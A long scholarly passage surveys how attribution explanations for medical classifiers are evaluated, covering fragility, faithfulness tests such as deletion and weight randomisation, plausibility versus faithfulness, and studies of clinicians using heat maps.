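A model can represent two inputs quite differently even when they look identical to a person. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) show this in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, using a small network trained on points arranged in circles. They moved test points slightly without changing the predicted class. The network's internal representations of some moved points were far from those of the original points and close to those of points in the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such cases because the model's behaviour has changed.

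An unchanged class is also weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a two-class model that reasoned at random would still predict the same class half the time. The prediction-saliency correlation that Zhang and colleagues computed for chest radiographs has the same weakness, because it uses the change in the prediction to judge how much the saliency map should change.

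Ju and colleagues tested this with a text classifier built in two stages. An extractor reads a whole sentence from a film review and selects about 20% of its words, and a second network predicts the sentiment from those words alone. The selected words therefore show what the prediction is based on, without an attribution method. The researchers then replaced 10% of the words in each sentence, searching for the replacements that changed the selection most while keeping the meaning similar and the predicted class the same. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the second network received none of the originally selected words or their synonyms. When they replaced 20% of the words, they found such a version for 50.5% of the sentences.

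The extractor still processed the whole sentence each time, so the model's reasoning may have been more similar across texts than the selected words suggest. Selecting so few words also makes it easier for all of them to change. But the experiment shows that a model can give the same answer to similar texts using different words from each, so step 3 does not always hold.

The step is safer for some models than for others. Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models that resist adversarial attacks, and leaving out predictions made with low confidence. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the change in the map with the change inside the model. If $h(x)$ is the activity of an internal layer, their relative representation stability is

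$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \frac{\big\| \big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(\tilde{x})\big) / \Phi(x) \big\|}{\max\big( \big\| \big(h(x) - h(\tilde{x})\big) / h(x) \big\|, \; c \big)}$$

where the divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, $c$ is a small constant, and the altered inputs $\tilde{x}$ keep the original class. A high value means that the map changed much more than the layer did. The formula breaks down when an attribution score is exactly zero. It can also be too lenient, because many internal changes have no effect on the prediction, and dividing by them makes an unstable map look better than it is.

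In one situation the model's reasoning is certainly the same, which is when someone explains the same input twice. If two runs of LIME on an unaltered record disagree, the difference comes entirely from LIME. Sampling noise is therefore better evidence of an inaccurate explanation than a successful attack is. (Two SHAP runs with different background patients are a partial exception, since each set of scores can be accurate relative to its own background.)

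### What the gradient gets right

Ghorbani and colleagues think the fragility comes from the network, not from a flaw in the attribution methods, because the gradient is correct at both the original and the perturbed input.

A result from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, makes this objection stronger. They define the infidelity of an attribution map as

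$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I} \Big[ \big( I^\top \Phi(x) - [\, S(x) - S(x - I) \,] \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. The first term is the drop in the class score that the map predicts for this change, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the changes affect one feature at a time and shrink towards zero, the map with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. So for very small changes of this kind, no other map is more faithful than the gradient, either before or after an attack.

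In the kidney classifier, whose score is ten times the larger of the two markers, the gradient map is fragile but faithfully describes local sensitivity. For the patient with creatinine at 0.51 and cystatin C at 0.50, the gradient is (10, 0). Lowering creatinine by 0.005 lowers the score by 0.05, and lowering cystatin C by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, both as the gradient predicts. If the two values swap, the gradient becomes (0, 10), which is again correct.

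A doctor would probably also take the explanation to mean that the result is positive because of creatinine. Setting creatinine to zero is a simple check on that reading. The score falls only from 5.1 to 5.0, because it then comes from cystatin C, and the result stays positive. Integrated gradients credits creatinine with all 5.1 points. This isn't an error either, since the score does build up through creatinine alone on the straight path from zero. The mistake is to read the attribution as the effect of removing creatinine.

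Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so one can judge it only against a definite claim, and that an attribution map does not by itself determine one. One reader may take the map as a forecast of how the score would change, another as a ranking of the features, and a third as a selection of the features that matter, and each reading requires a different test.

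Suppose the explanation names only creatinine. Two common tests for selected features are sufficiency, which measures how little the score falls when only those features remain, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far it falls when they are removed. The score stays at 5.1 with creatinine alone and falls by just 0.1 without it, so the explanation is perfectly sufficient but hardly comprehensive. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

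Fragility refutes claims about how a classifier treats similar cases. An auditor who looks at one patient's map might conclude that the classifier calls similar patients positive because of creatinine. That conclusion is wrong if a patient who differs by 0.01 on each marker gets the opposite map. Similarly, if an invisible change moves a heat map from the left lung to the right, the first map does not show that the classifier relies on the left lung for similar radiographs. Fragility does not refute the narrower claim that the score was sensitive to creatinine, or to the left lung, at the original input.

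In medicine, people usually want an explanation that also holds for nearby inputs. A doctor has little use for a reason that holds at a creatinine value of 0.51 but not at 0.50, because the laboratory cannot reliably tell the two apart.

### Stable maps that explain nothing

Robustness alone can't show that an explanation is faithful. Yeh and colleagues note that the map least sensitive to the input is a constant one, which is the same for every patient and every model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on using explanations to evaluate models, still argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones.

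Measuring infidelity detects such a map if the test covers more than one kind of patient. The table shows the infidelity of three maps for the kidney classifier when one of the two markers, chosen with equal probability, is set to zero. SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as before.

| Map | Patient at (0.51, 0.50) | Patient at (0.90, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 12.5 | 0.5 |
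| SmoothGrad | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Constant map of (5, 5) | 6.1 | 6.25 |

The constant map matches SmoothGrad for the first patient because equal scores happen to suit that patient's nearly equal markers. It does far worse for the second patient, whose result depends almost entirely on creatinine. SmoothGrad is steadier than the simple gradient for the first patient and does no worse for the second. This agrees with Yeh and colleagues' finding that moderate smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity.

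SmoothGrad's advantage depends on the size of the change, though. If the first patient's creatinine drops by 0.005, SmoothGrad predicts that the score will fall by 0.026. The score actually falls by 0.05, exactly as the simple gradient predicts.

### Deletion and insertion

Since stability cannot establish faithfulness, researchers also test explanations against the model's behaviour. The deletion test removes features in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the scores are faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores features in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. The usual result is the area under each curve. Another summary, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is based on the average loss of confidence over $N$ inputs:

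$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)}) \Big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ is input $i$ after alteration of its top $k$ per cent of features.

A deletion test that removes one feature at a time can miss important features when they are redundant. The kidney classifier's score depends only on two markers, but deleting either one alone barely changes it, so the test would identify neither as important. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem for credit decisions in which either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty.

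A deeper objection comes from Ju and colleagues, who point out that the deletion test is itself an attribution method. Deleting a single word and recording the loss of confidence is exactly what the leave-one-out method does. The test may therefore measure how closely a method resembles the test, not how faithful it is. To demonstrate this, they compared three methods on film-review sentences:

- Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output.
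- Marg averages over other words that a language model considers likely in that position.
- HEDGE replaces all the other words with blank padding and measures how strongly the remaining ones support the prediction.

The table shows AOPC for three ways of altering the text, with the best result for each in bold. The last column gives the results of padding the words the method ranked as unimportant. Higher values are better in all columns.

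| Method | Delete words | Replace with likely words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods at all. That seems too strong, since a method that did no better than a random ranking under every kind of alteration would be hard to defend. But a small lead under one kind of alteration is poor evidence that a method is better.

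Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A radiograph with squares blacked out may confuse a classifier wherever the squares are. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires attribution scores to predict the effects of a set of interventions to within some tolerance, and the model to have been trained on such interventions. Few medical classifiers would meet the second requirement, because developers seldom train them on images with parts missing.

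*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cautions that even an excellent deletion score indicates only that the explanation captures the model's current decision process, not that the model relies on the evidence its developers intended. For example, if a model relies on a chest drain, a heat map that highlights the drain would score well.

### Retraining, realistic replacement and random weights

One way to handle strange inputs is to retrain the model on them. Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features from images, trained new models on what was left, and measured the loss of accuracy. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. However, the retrained model may rely on different features from the original. If developers removed creatinine from every record and retrained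 the kidney classifier, the new version could use cystatin C and lose almost no accuracy. The test would then rate creatinine as unimportant, even for patients whose original score depended on it. Retraining therefore measures whether the remaining data contain the same information more than it measures what the original classifier used.

Another answer is to replace features with realistic values. ROAD ("remove and debias") fills each gap with values estimated from its neighbours, plus a little noise. This keeps the input closer to the training data and makes it harder for the model to use the shape of the gap. But a good estimate can restore the information that the test is supposed to remove. If neighbouring pixels predict a missing pixel well, replacing it changes very little, even if the classifier relies heavily on that part of the image.

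The weight randomisation test changes the model rather than the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it on the grounds that a model's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that does not depend on the weights cannot help debug the model. The tester replaces trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in a single layer while the others keep their trained weights, and compares the new maps with the original.

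Passing this test shows little, because even random noise, drawn afresh for each map, would pass. Failing it is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. It used tasks with several objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both the simple gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced visibly different maps for a random network. Such tasks are useful because the tester knows roughly what a faithful map should highlight, which is almost never the case for a real radiograph.

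### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran several of these tests on medical data. They used 873,710 electrocardiograms from 192,257 patients in Utrecht and reduced each recording to one representative heartbeat. For each of nine findings, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 90 in all. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every finding. They compared 12 attribution methods on a test set of 1,351 recordings.

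The deletion test replaced the data points with the largest absolute attribution scores, 1% at a time, until 30% of the recording had been altered. The new values were interpolated from neighbouring points, with added noise, in an adaptation of ROAD. If the attribution method is faithful, the AUC should fall steeply.

| Method | AUC after replacing the top 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
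| Simple gradient, input times gradient, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, so the points that SmoothGrad ranked highest were clearly important to the networks. Grad-CAM did worst. The main results include no random ranking for comparison, so the middle of the table is hard to interpret. If replacing a random 30% of points also lowered the AUC to 0.75, most of these methods would have found nothing especially important.

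The weight randomisation test led to a different conclusion about SmoothGrad. For most methods, the correlation between the original map and the map from a fully randomised network fell to nearly zero, but it did not for SmoothGrad, the simple gradient or guided backpropagation. Arends and colleagues conclude that the maps from these three methods do not depend entirely on what the network has learned. They ran this test on only one network, an atrial fibrillation classifier.

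A random convolutional network's gradient map may resemble the original map even if both are accurate. Every recording contains a heartbeat with the same sharp spike in roughly the same place, and even a random network may be most sensitive near that spike. Comparing maps from two unrelated random networks would show how much correlation comes from the shape of the heartbeat alone.

Arends and colleagues also compared maps from networks trained on the same data with different starting weights. The average correlation was 0.52 across all methods, ranging from 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. They count this inconsistency as a failing because networks that compute the same function should receive similar attributions.

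But two networks with similar accuracy can still compute different functions. Jacovi and Goldberg list the idea that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way as another of the field's untested assumptions. Arends and colleagues themselves suggest that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid internal representations. If so, a faithful method should give different maps for such networks. The low correlations are still a problem for anyone hoping to discover new signs of disease from one network's heat maps, because another equally accurate network might highlight something else.

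### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Poolpol and colleagues examined the deletion test itself. Their classifier is a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. Accuracy was only 57%, but this matters less here because an explanation can be faithful to a poor model.

They removed patches of the scan in four ways. Three painted over the patch with black, white, or the darkest value in that scan. The black and white values lay far outside the normal range. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer skip the patch. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers, Grad-SAM weights attention maps by their gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't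 average the gradients.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a good method scores almost the same as a random ranking. Every score in that column is close to 0.333, the area for a model that always gave the three classes equal probability. The black patches probably disrupted the network so badly that their position made no difference. A hospital that tested its heat maps only this way could wrongly conclude that they were all worthless.

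The figures from Poolpol and colleagues support a weaker conclusion than their statement that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one removes the patches. One of the same two methods leads in every column, with overlapping confidence intervals between them, and HiResCAM is always last among the methods in the table. The gap between the best method and a random ranking does change, from 0.009 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking. Painting with the darkest value separates the methods almost as well, with a gap of 0.153.

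The researchers prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without adding an artificial one. But they do not describe training the classifier with patches missing, so these inputs may also be unlike its training data.

Deletion and insertion tests gave different results for some methods. With attention masking, Grad-SAM clearly beat a random ranking at deletion (0.412 vs. 0.512), but its insertion score was barely higher than random (0.525 vs. 0.505), and the confidence intervals overlapped. Grad-SAM apparently found patches that the classifier needed but that were not enough to restore its confidence. The difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency therefore also appears in a real classifier.

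Some of Grad-CAM's success came from using maps specific to the class being explained, whereas plain attention maps are the same for every class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes to make the comparison fairer, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than both plain attention methods.

### Testing both maps on both inputs

Neither of these studies attacked the explanations, and the attack studies mostly compared maps with each other rather than with the classifier's behaviour. Combining the two kinds of test would help determine whether a particular attack exposed an unfaithful map. An auditor could run a deletion test on the altered input using the map from before the attack, the map from after it, and a random ranking for comparison.

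If the new map does better there than the old one, the classifier has probably changed what it relies on, and the new map reflects that change. If the old map still does better, the new map has become less faithful though the classifier has changed little. In the kidney classifier, the new gradient map does better because only cystatin C affects the score locally after the swap.

The auditor should repeat this with several attribution methods. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper on medical image classifiers, gives similar advice for networks whose heat maps change after further training while their accuracy stays the same. It argues that results from a single method cannot distinguish a change in the model from a quirk of the method.

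## Why plausibility matters and how it misleads

A radiologist at a workstation cannot run a deletion test on a heat map, so in practice they judge its plausibility by looking at whether it makes medical sense. Ivankay and colleagues designed DARE, their attack on biomedical text classifiers, out of concern that an explanation could be plausible but unfaithful. However, they use "plausibility" to mean two different things in their paper.

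Explanation plausibility is whether a specialist would find the attribution map convincing, while perturbation plausibility is whether the altered input still looks like a genuine case. One can occur without the other. When Zhang and colleagues moved the importance on chest radiographs into the top right corner, the radiographs still looked ordinary, but no radiologist would accept an empty corner as a reason to diagnose an enlarged heart. Conversely, a drug review that mentions an eight-year-old mother is hard to believe, yet its explanation could still highlight sensible words such as the drug and the symptom.

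Ivankay and colleagues control plausibility in DARE's robustness constant through the distance in meaning between the original and altered texts. A small distance keeps the texts similar, but it does not measure whether a doctor would believe the new attribution map, so the experiments do not show how convincing the altered explanations were.

### Convincing lies

Suppose a network detects pneumothorax on chest radiographs. It could rely on the visible edge of the collapsed lung, or on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. Its map could then be any of the following:

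| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The network relies on the lung edge, and the map highlights the lung edge. | The network relies on the drain, and the map highlights the drain. |
| Unfaithful | The network relies on the drain, but the map highlights the lung edge. | The network relies on the lung edge, but the map highlights the shoulder. |

A map that correctly highlights the drain looks wrong to a radiologist, but it is very useful because it reveals the shortcut and shows that the network may miss patients who have not been treated yet. A map that wrongly highlights the shoulder could lead a doctor to reject a correct prediction, though it also gives grounds for suspicion. If the network relies on the drain but the map highlights the lung edge, the map hides the shortcut.

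Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how the model behaves. Ivankay and colleagues credit them with this idea. They call such explanations "convincing lies" and consider them especially harmful because specialists are less likely to spot them than "unconvincing lies", which are equally unfaithful but look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg had also written that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when its faithfulness has legal consequences.

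Rizzo and colleagues divide an explanation into evidence and interpretation. A gradient is evidence, since software computes it directly from the model. "These pixels led to the diagnosis" is an interpretation, a hypothesis about how the model uses that evidence. In the kidney classifier, the evidence was correct and the mistake lay in the interpretation. One possible score for the faithfulness of a whole explanation is

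$$\Phi = \sum_i \varepsilon_i \, \varphi_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is how much of the model's processing step $i$ the evidence covers, and $\varphi_i$ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. The formula is hard to apply. For attention weights, Rizzo and colleagues measure coverage by the attention layer's share of the model's parameters, but a layer with few parameters can still determine the outcome.

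It's also uncertain how well plausible but unfaithful explanations persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received AI predictions with "bogus explanations", which had high plausibility and low faithfulness. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw the bogus explanations followed the AI. Doctors may behave quite differently from lay people guessing about pop songs, but the result is a reason to test whether such explanations mislead people instead of assuming that they do.

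### Why experts need explanations they can check

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) argues that plausibility matters because clinicians compare an explanation with their own knowledge to verify the AI's decision and find possible errors. The paper treats faithfulness as a prerequisite. An implausible explanation is a warning about the prediction if the explanation is faithful, but an unfaithful explanation reveals little about the prediction, whether or not it looks plausible.

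Some radiologists already use heat maps in this way. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study on chest X-ray software, one radiologist said the heat map boosted their confidence "because I can see what it saw". This natural reading assumes that the map is faithful.

### Rewarding agreement with the expert

Researchers also often use plausibility to grade explanation methods. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Weina Jin and colleagues, 2023) argues against this practice. It cites a review in which 181 papers proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively. Plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of them (38%). The usual test compares the attribution map with a region an expert has marked.

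Their main objection is that the expert's marking is the wrong standard for judging an explanation, because it shows where the disease is rather than how the classifier reached its prediction. If the pneumothorax network relies on the drain, a method that highlights the lung edge scores better than one that faithfully highlights the drain. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection, on the grounds that the expert's knowledge is independent of the model.

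Developers can raise a plausibility score in two ways. They can train the classifier to use the features that experts use, which may improve its predictions but does not change the explanation method. Or they can keep the classifier and choose an explanation method whose maps look more convincing. Unless they consider whether the predictions are correct when choosing the method, the maps will look more convincing for wrong predictions too.

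Weina Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. Such an explanation can still be faithful to the model. For example, a network might base its prediction on the right nodule but wrongly classify it as malignant. A map that highlights the nodule would then be faithful and still make the wrong diagnosis easier to believe.

To illustrate the problem, the researchers compared 16 attribution methods on networks that grade brain tumours from MRI scans with about 89% accuracy. They measured plausibility by how much of the highlighted area fell inside the tumour. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This is partly arithmetic, because the networks made the same errors whichever method explained them. In earlier work, the group had also found no significant difference in plausibility between correct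 and incorrect predictions. The researchers acknowledge that the methods differed in faithfulness, so the experiment does not show whether choosing the most plausible of several faithful methods would have the same effect.

They also prove that plausibility cannot make a doctor and an AI system more accurate together than the better of the two alone if it is unrelated to whether the AI is right. Suppose the doctor's accuracy is $a_D$, the AI's is $a_M$, and the doctor accepts a share $q$ of the AI's answers, regardless of whether they are correct. The accuracy of the team is then

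$$q \, a_M + (1-q)\, a_D$$

which is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two values. With $a_D = 0.80$, $a_M = 0.85$ and $q = 0.90$, it is 0.845, slightly worse than the AI alone.

Now suppose explanations of correct answers are more convincing, so the doctor accepts 95% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The doctor still accepts about 90% overall, but the team's accuracy rises to 0.89. The calculation assumes that the doctor either takes the AI's answer or decides independently, and that the doctor is equally accurate on every case. In practice, doctors and AI systems may get the same scans wrong, which would reduce the gain.

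The argument also depends on plausible explanations making doctors more likely to accept a prediction. To test this, the researchers reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons rated how closely each heat map matched their own clinical judgement, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. The researchers conclude that plausibility increases agreement, even after adjusting for how easy each scan was. However, they did not adjust for the neurosurgeon's initial diagnosis. A neurosurgeon who had already reached the same diagnosis as the AI might well have rated its map more highly for that reason, which could explain at least part of the difference in ratings.

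### Replies to the criticism

One argument for plausibility is that people can't use an explanation that makes no sense to them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, and intelligibility as a prerequisite for usefulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, also lists plausibility as a desirable property, because explanations that match human expectations are easier to interpret and accept.

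Calling plausibility a prerequisite seems too strong. Weina Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies a bee by the flower it sits on. A heat map over the flower is confusing on its own, but a caption naming the flower makes the explanation clear, even though the flower is a bad reason to identify a bee. Similarly, a radiologist could easily understand and reject a heat map captioned "chest drain".

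Plausibility can be a useful clue to faithfulness when there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the right features, though such evidence is often what the explanation was supposed to provide. If a network does rely on the tumour, methods that find the tumour will tend to score well on both properties. Weina Jin and colleagues show that plausibility and faithfulness are statistically independent under their causal assumptions, but their result holds for a given explanation, and someone who compares several methods is comparing different explanations.

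In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal on ethical grounds, because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct. But Rizzo and colleagues call plausibility important, though not indispensable, and recommend balancing it with faithfulness so that clinicians can act on what they learn.

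Weina Jin and colleagues themselves offer the most practical compromise, which is to keep measuring plausibility but grade a method by how well the plausibility of its maps separates correct predictions from wrong ones. On brain tumour grading, the correlation between plausibility and the probability the network gave to the correct grade was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 methods, so the look of a map would have given a doctor only limited help in deciding whether to trust a prediction.

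### Heat maps against experts' markings

Most tests of plausibility in medical imaging measure localisation by comparing a heat map with an expert's marking of the abnormality. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight attribution methods on two sets of chest radiographs, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia.

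The researchers treated each pixel's score as a guess at whether the pixel lay inside the marking. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the marking, and recall is the share of marked pixels that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises both across all score cut-offs, and a perfect map scores 1. As a low baseline, they averaged all the markings in the training and validation data into one map and used it for every patient. As a high baseline, they trained separate networks to find the abnormality directly.

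| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate attribution method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average marking, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Most accurate attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better on either dataset than the average marking, a fixed picture of where the disease usually appears. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients matched the boxes better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

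Saporta and colleagues (2022) also found that attribution methods located findings on chest radiographs less accurately than human experts. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa et al., 2024) compared six methods with three musculoskeletal radiologists' consensus boxes around fractures, metal implants and arthritis in the arm and shoulder. AUPRC ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, while the average radiologist scored 0.816.

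*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, published in 2026, reports a much closer match between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of lesions. Across 912 CT images, the average intersection over union was 0.72, and the highest-scoring point fell inside the lesion in 91% of cases. This is a different measure on a different task, so the result does not show how much the methods themselves have improved.

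This 2022 review points out that the quality of a heat map depends on the classifier as well as the attribution method, so a better map may simply come from a better classifier.

### Why good localisation does not show faithfulness

The networks that Arun and colleagues trained to localise disease had the highest scores in their test. These networks are separate from the classifier and use no information about how it works, so a high localisation score doesn't show that a map explains a pneumothorax classifier's predictions.

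A coarse heat map can also match the marking by accident. One cell of Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid covers almost three centimetres of a chest radiograph 40 centimetres wide. A chest drain usually lies in the same space as the air around the lung. If a network relies on the drain, its map could still overlap the marked pneumothorax and score fairly well.

XRAI localised best in the study by Arun and colleagues, and its maps were also the most similar between separately trained networks, but it failed their weight randomisation test. Even with fully random weights, its maps resembled the originals more than maps of different patients resembled one another. That threshold is strict, since two maps of the same radiograph share its anatomy. XRAI also passed the test that Venkatesh and colleagues ran on bone and joint images, so the failure may not be general. Still, its lead in localisation may come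 partly from the way it divides the image into regions rather than from what the network learned.

Poor localisation does not prove that a map is unfaithful either. A classifier may need only part of a lesion to detect the disease, and a faithful map would then leave the rest unmarked.

### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

If implausible but faithful maps expose shortcuts, clinicians who see the maps should make fewer mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from a deliberately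 biased one. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations.

| Condition | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still did not recover from the biased predictions. The explanations improved accuracy with the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is possible, but this result is no reason to rely on one. The study also weakens the assumption behind the ranking of convincing and unconvincing lies, since these clinicians often failed to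 act on explanations that should have looked wrong.

People can follow bad advice even without an explanation, and an explanation has to overcome this tendency before it can improve safety. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

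*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table shows how many of the studies measured each outcome directly. "Safety" here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions uncritically.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
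|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually made clinicians feel better informed and more trusting, but the few safety tests were evenly split between positive and negative results. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that researchers had chosen for being wrong, though some might have made the same mistakes unaided. Both positive studies used explanations designed to make clinicians think more carefully, such as contrasting explanations.

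The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions probably overstate the benefit of explanations, because some also include the benefit of the prediction itself. One positive example in the review is a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 88.5% with AI predictions and heat maps. But the predictions alone raised it to 87.7%, and the further gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant. In the review's only real-time deployment, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

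Study design can also hide the risk. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so a more persuasive explanation could hardly do harm. In the 2026 lung CT study, three radiologists read each scan first without heat maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Seeing each scan a second time may have contributed to this improvement.

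Most of the evidence is also weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, and 33 of the 51 involved ten clinicians or fewer.

### Clinicians and deliberately altered explanations

The safety tests that Ud Din and colleagues describe gave clinicians wrong predictions, more detailed explanations or different styles of explanation, but never an explanation altered by an adversarial attack. The two physicians in the study by Zhang and colleagues examined perturbed radiographs, not manipulated heat maps. The harm that a fragile explanation could do to a diagnosis is therefore still largely inferred.

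*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports the closest experiment. Clinicians chose an insulin dose first alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and finally with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling the contributions among the features, but kept the recommended dose the same.

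This resembles a successful attack, because the prediction is unchanged and the explanation is false. However, experts reviewed the faulty explanations to ensure that none matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. The experiment therefore tested unconvincing false explanations, whereas an attacker would prefer convincing ones. A direct test would use an attack to move the heat map from one lobe of the lung to another believable place, then compare the decisions radiologists make when shown the original map, the altered map or no map.

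### What a single test lets through

Suppose a hospital wants to screen explanations for the pneumothorax network that relies on chest drains. A robustness test alone would accept a map that is identical for every patient, and a localisation test alone would accept the output of a separate network that finds collapsed lungs. Faithfulness to a single image is not enough either, because a gradient map can be correct for that image and change completely when the image is compressed.

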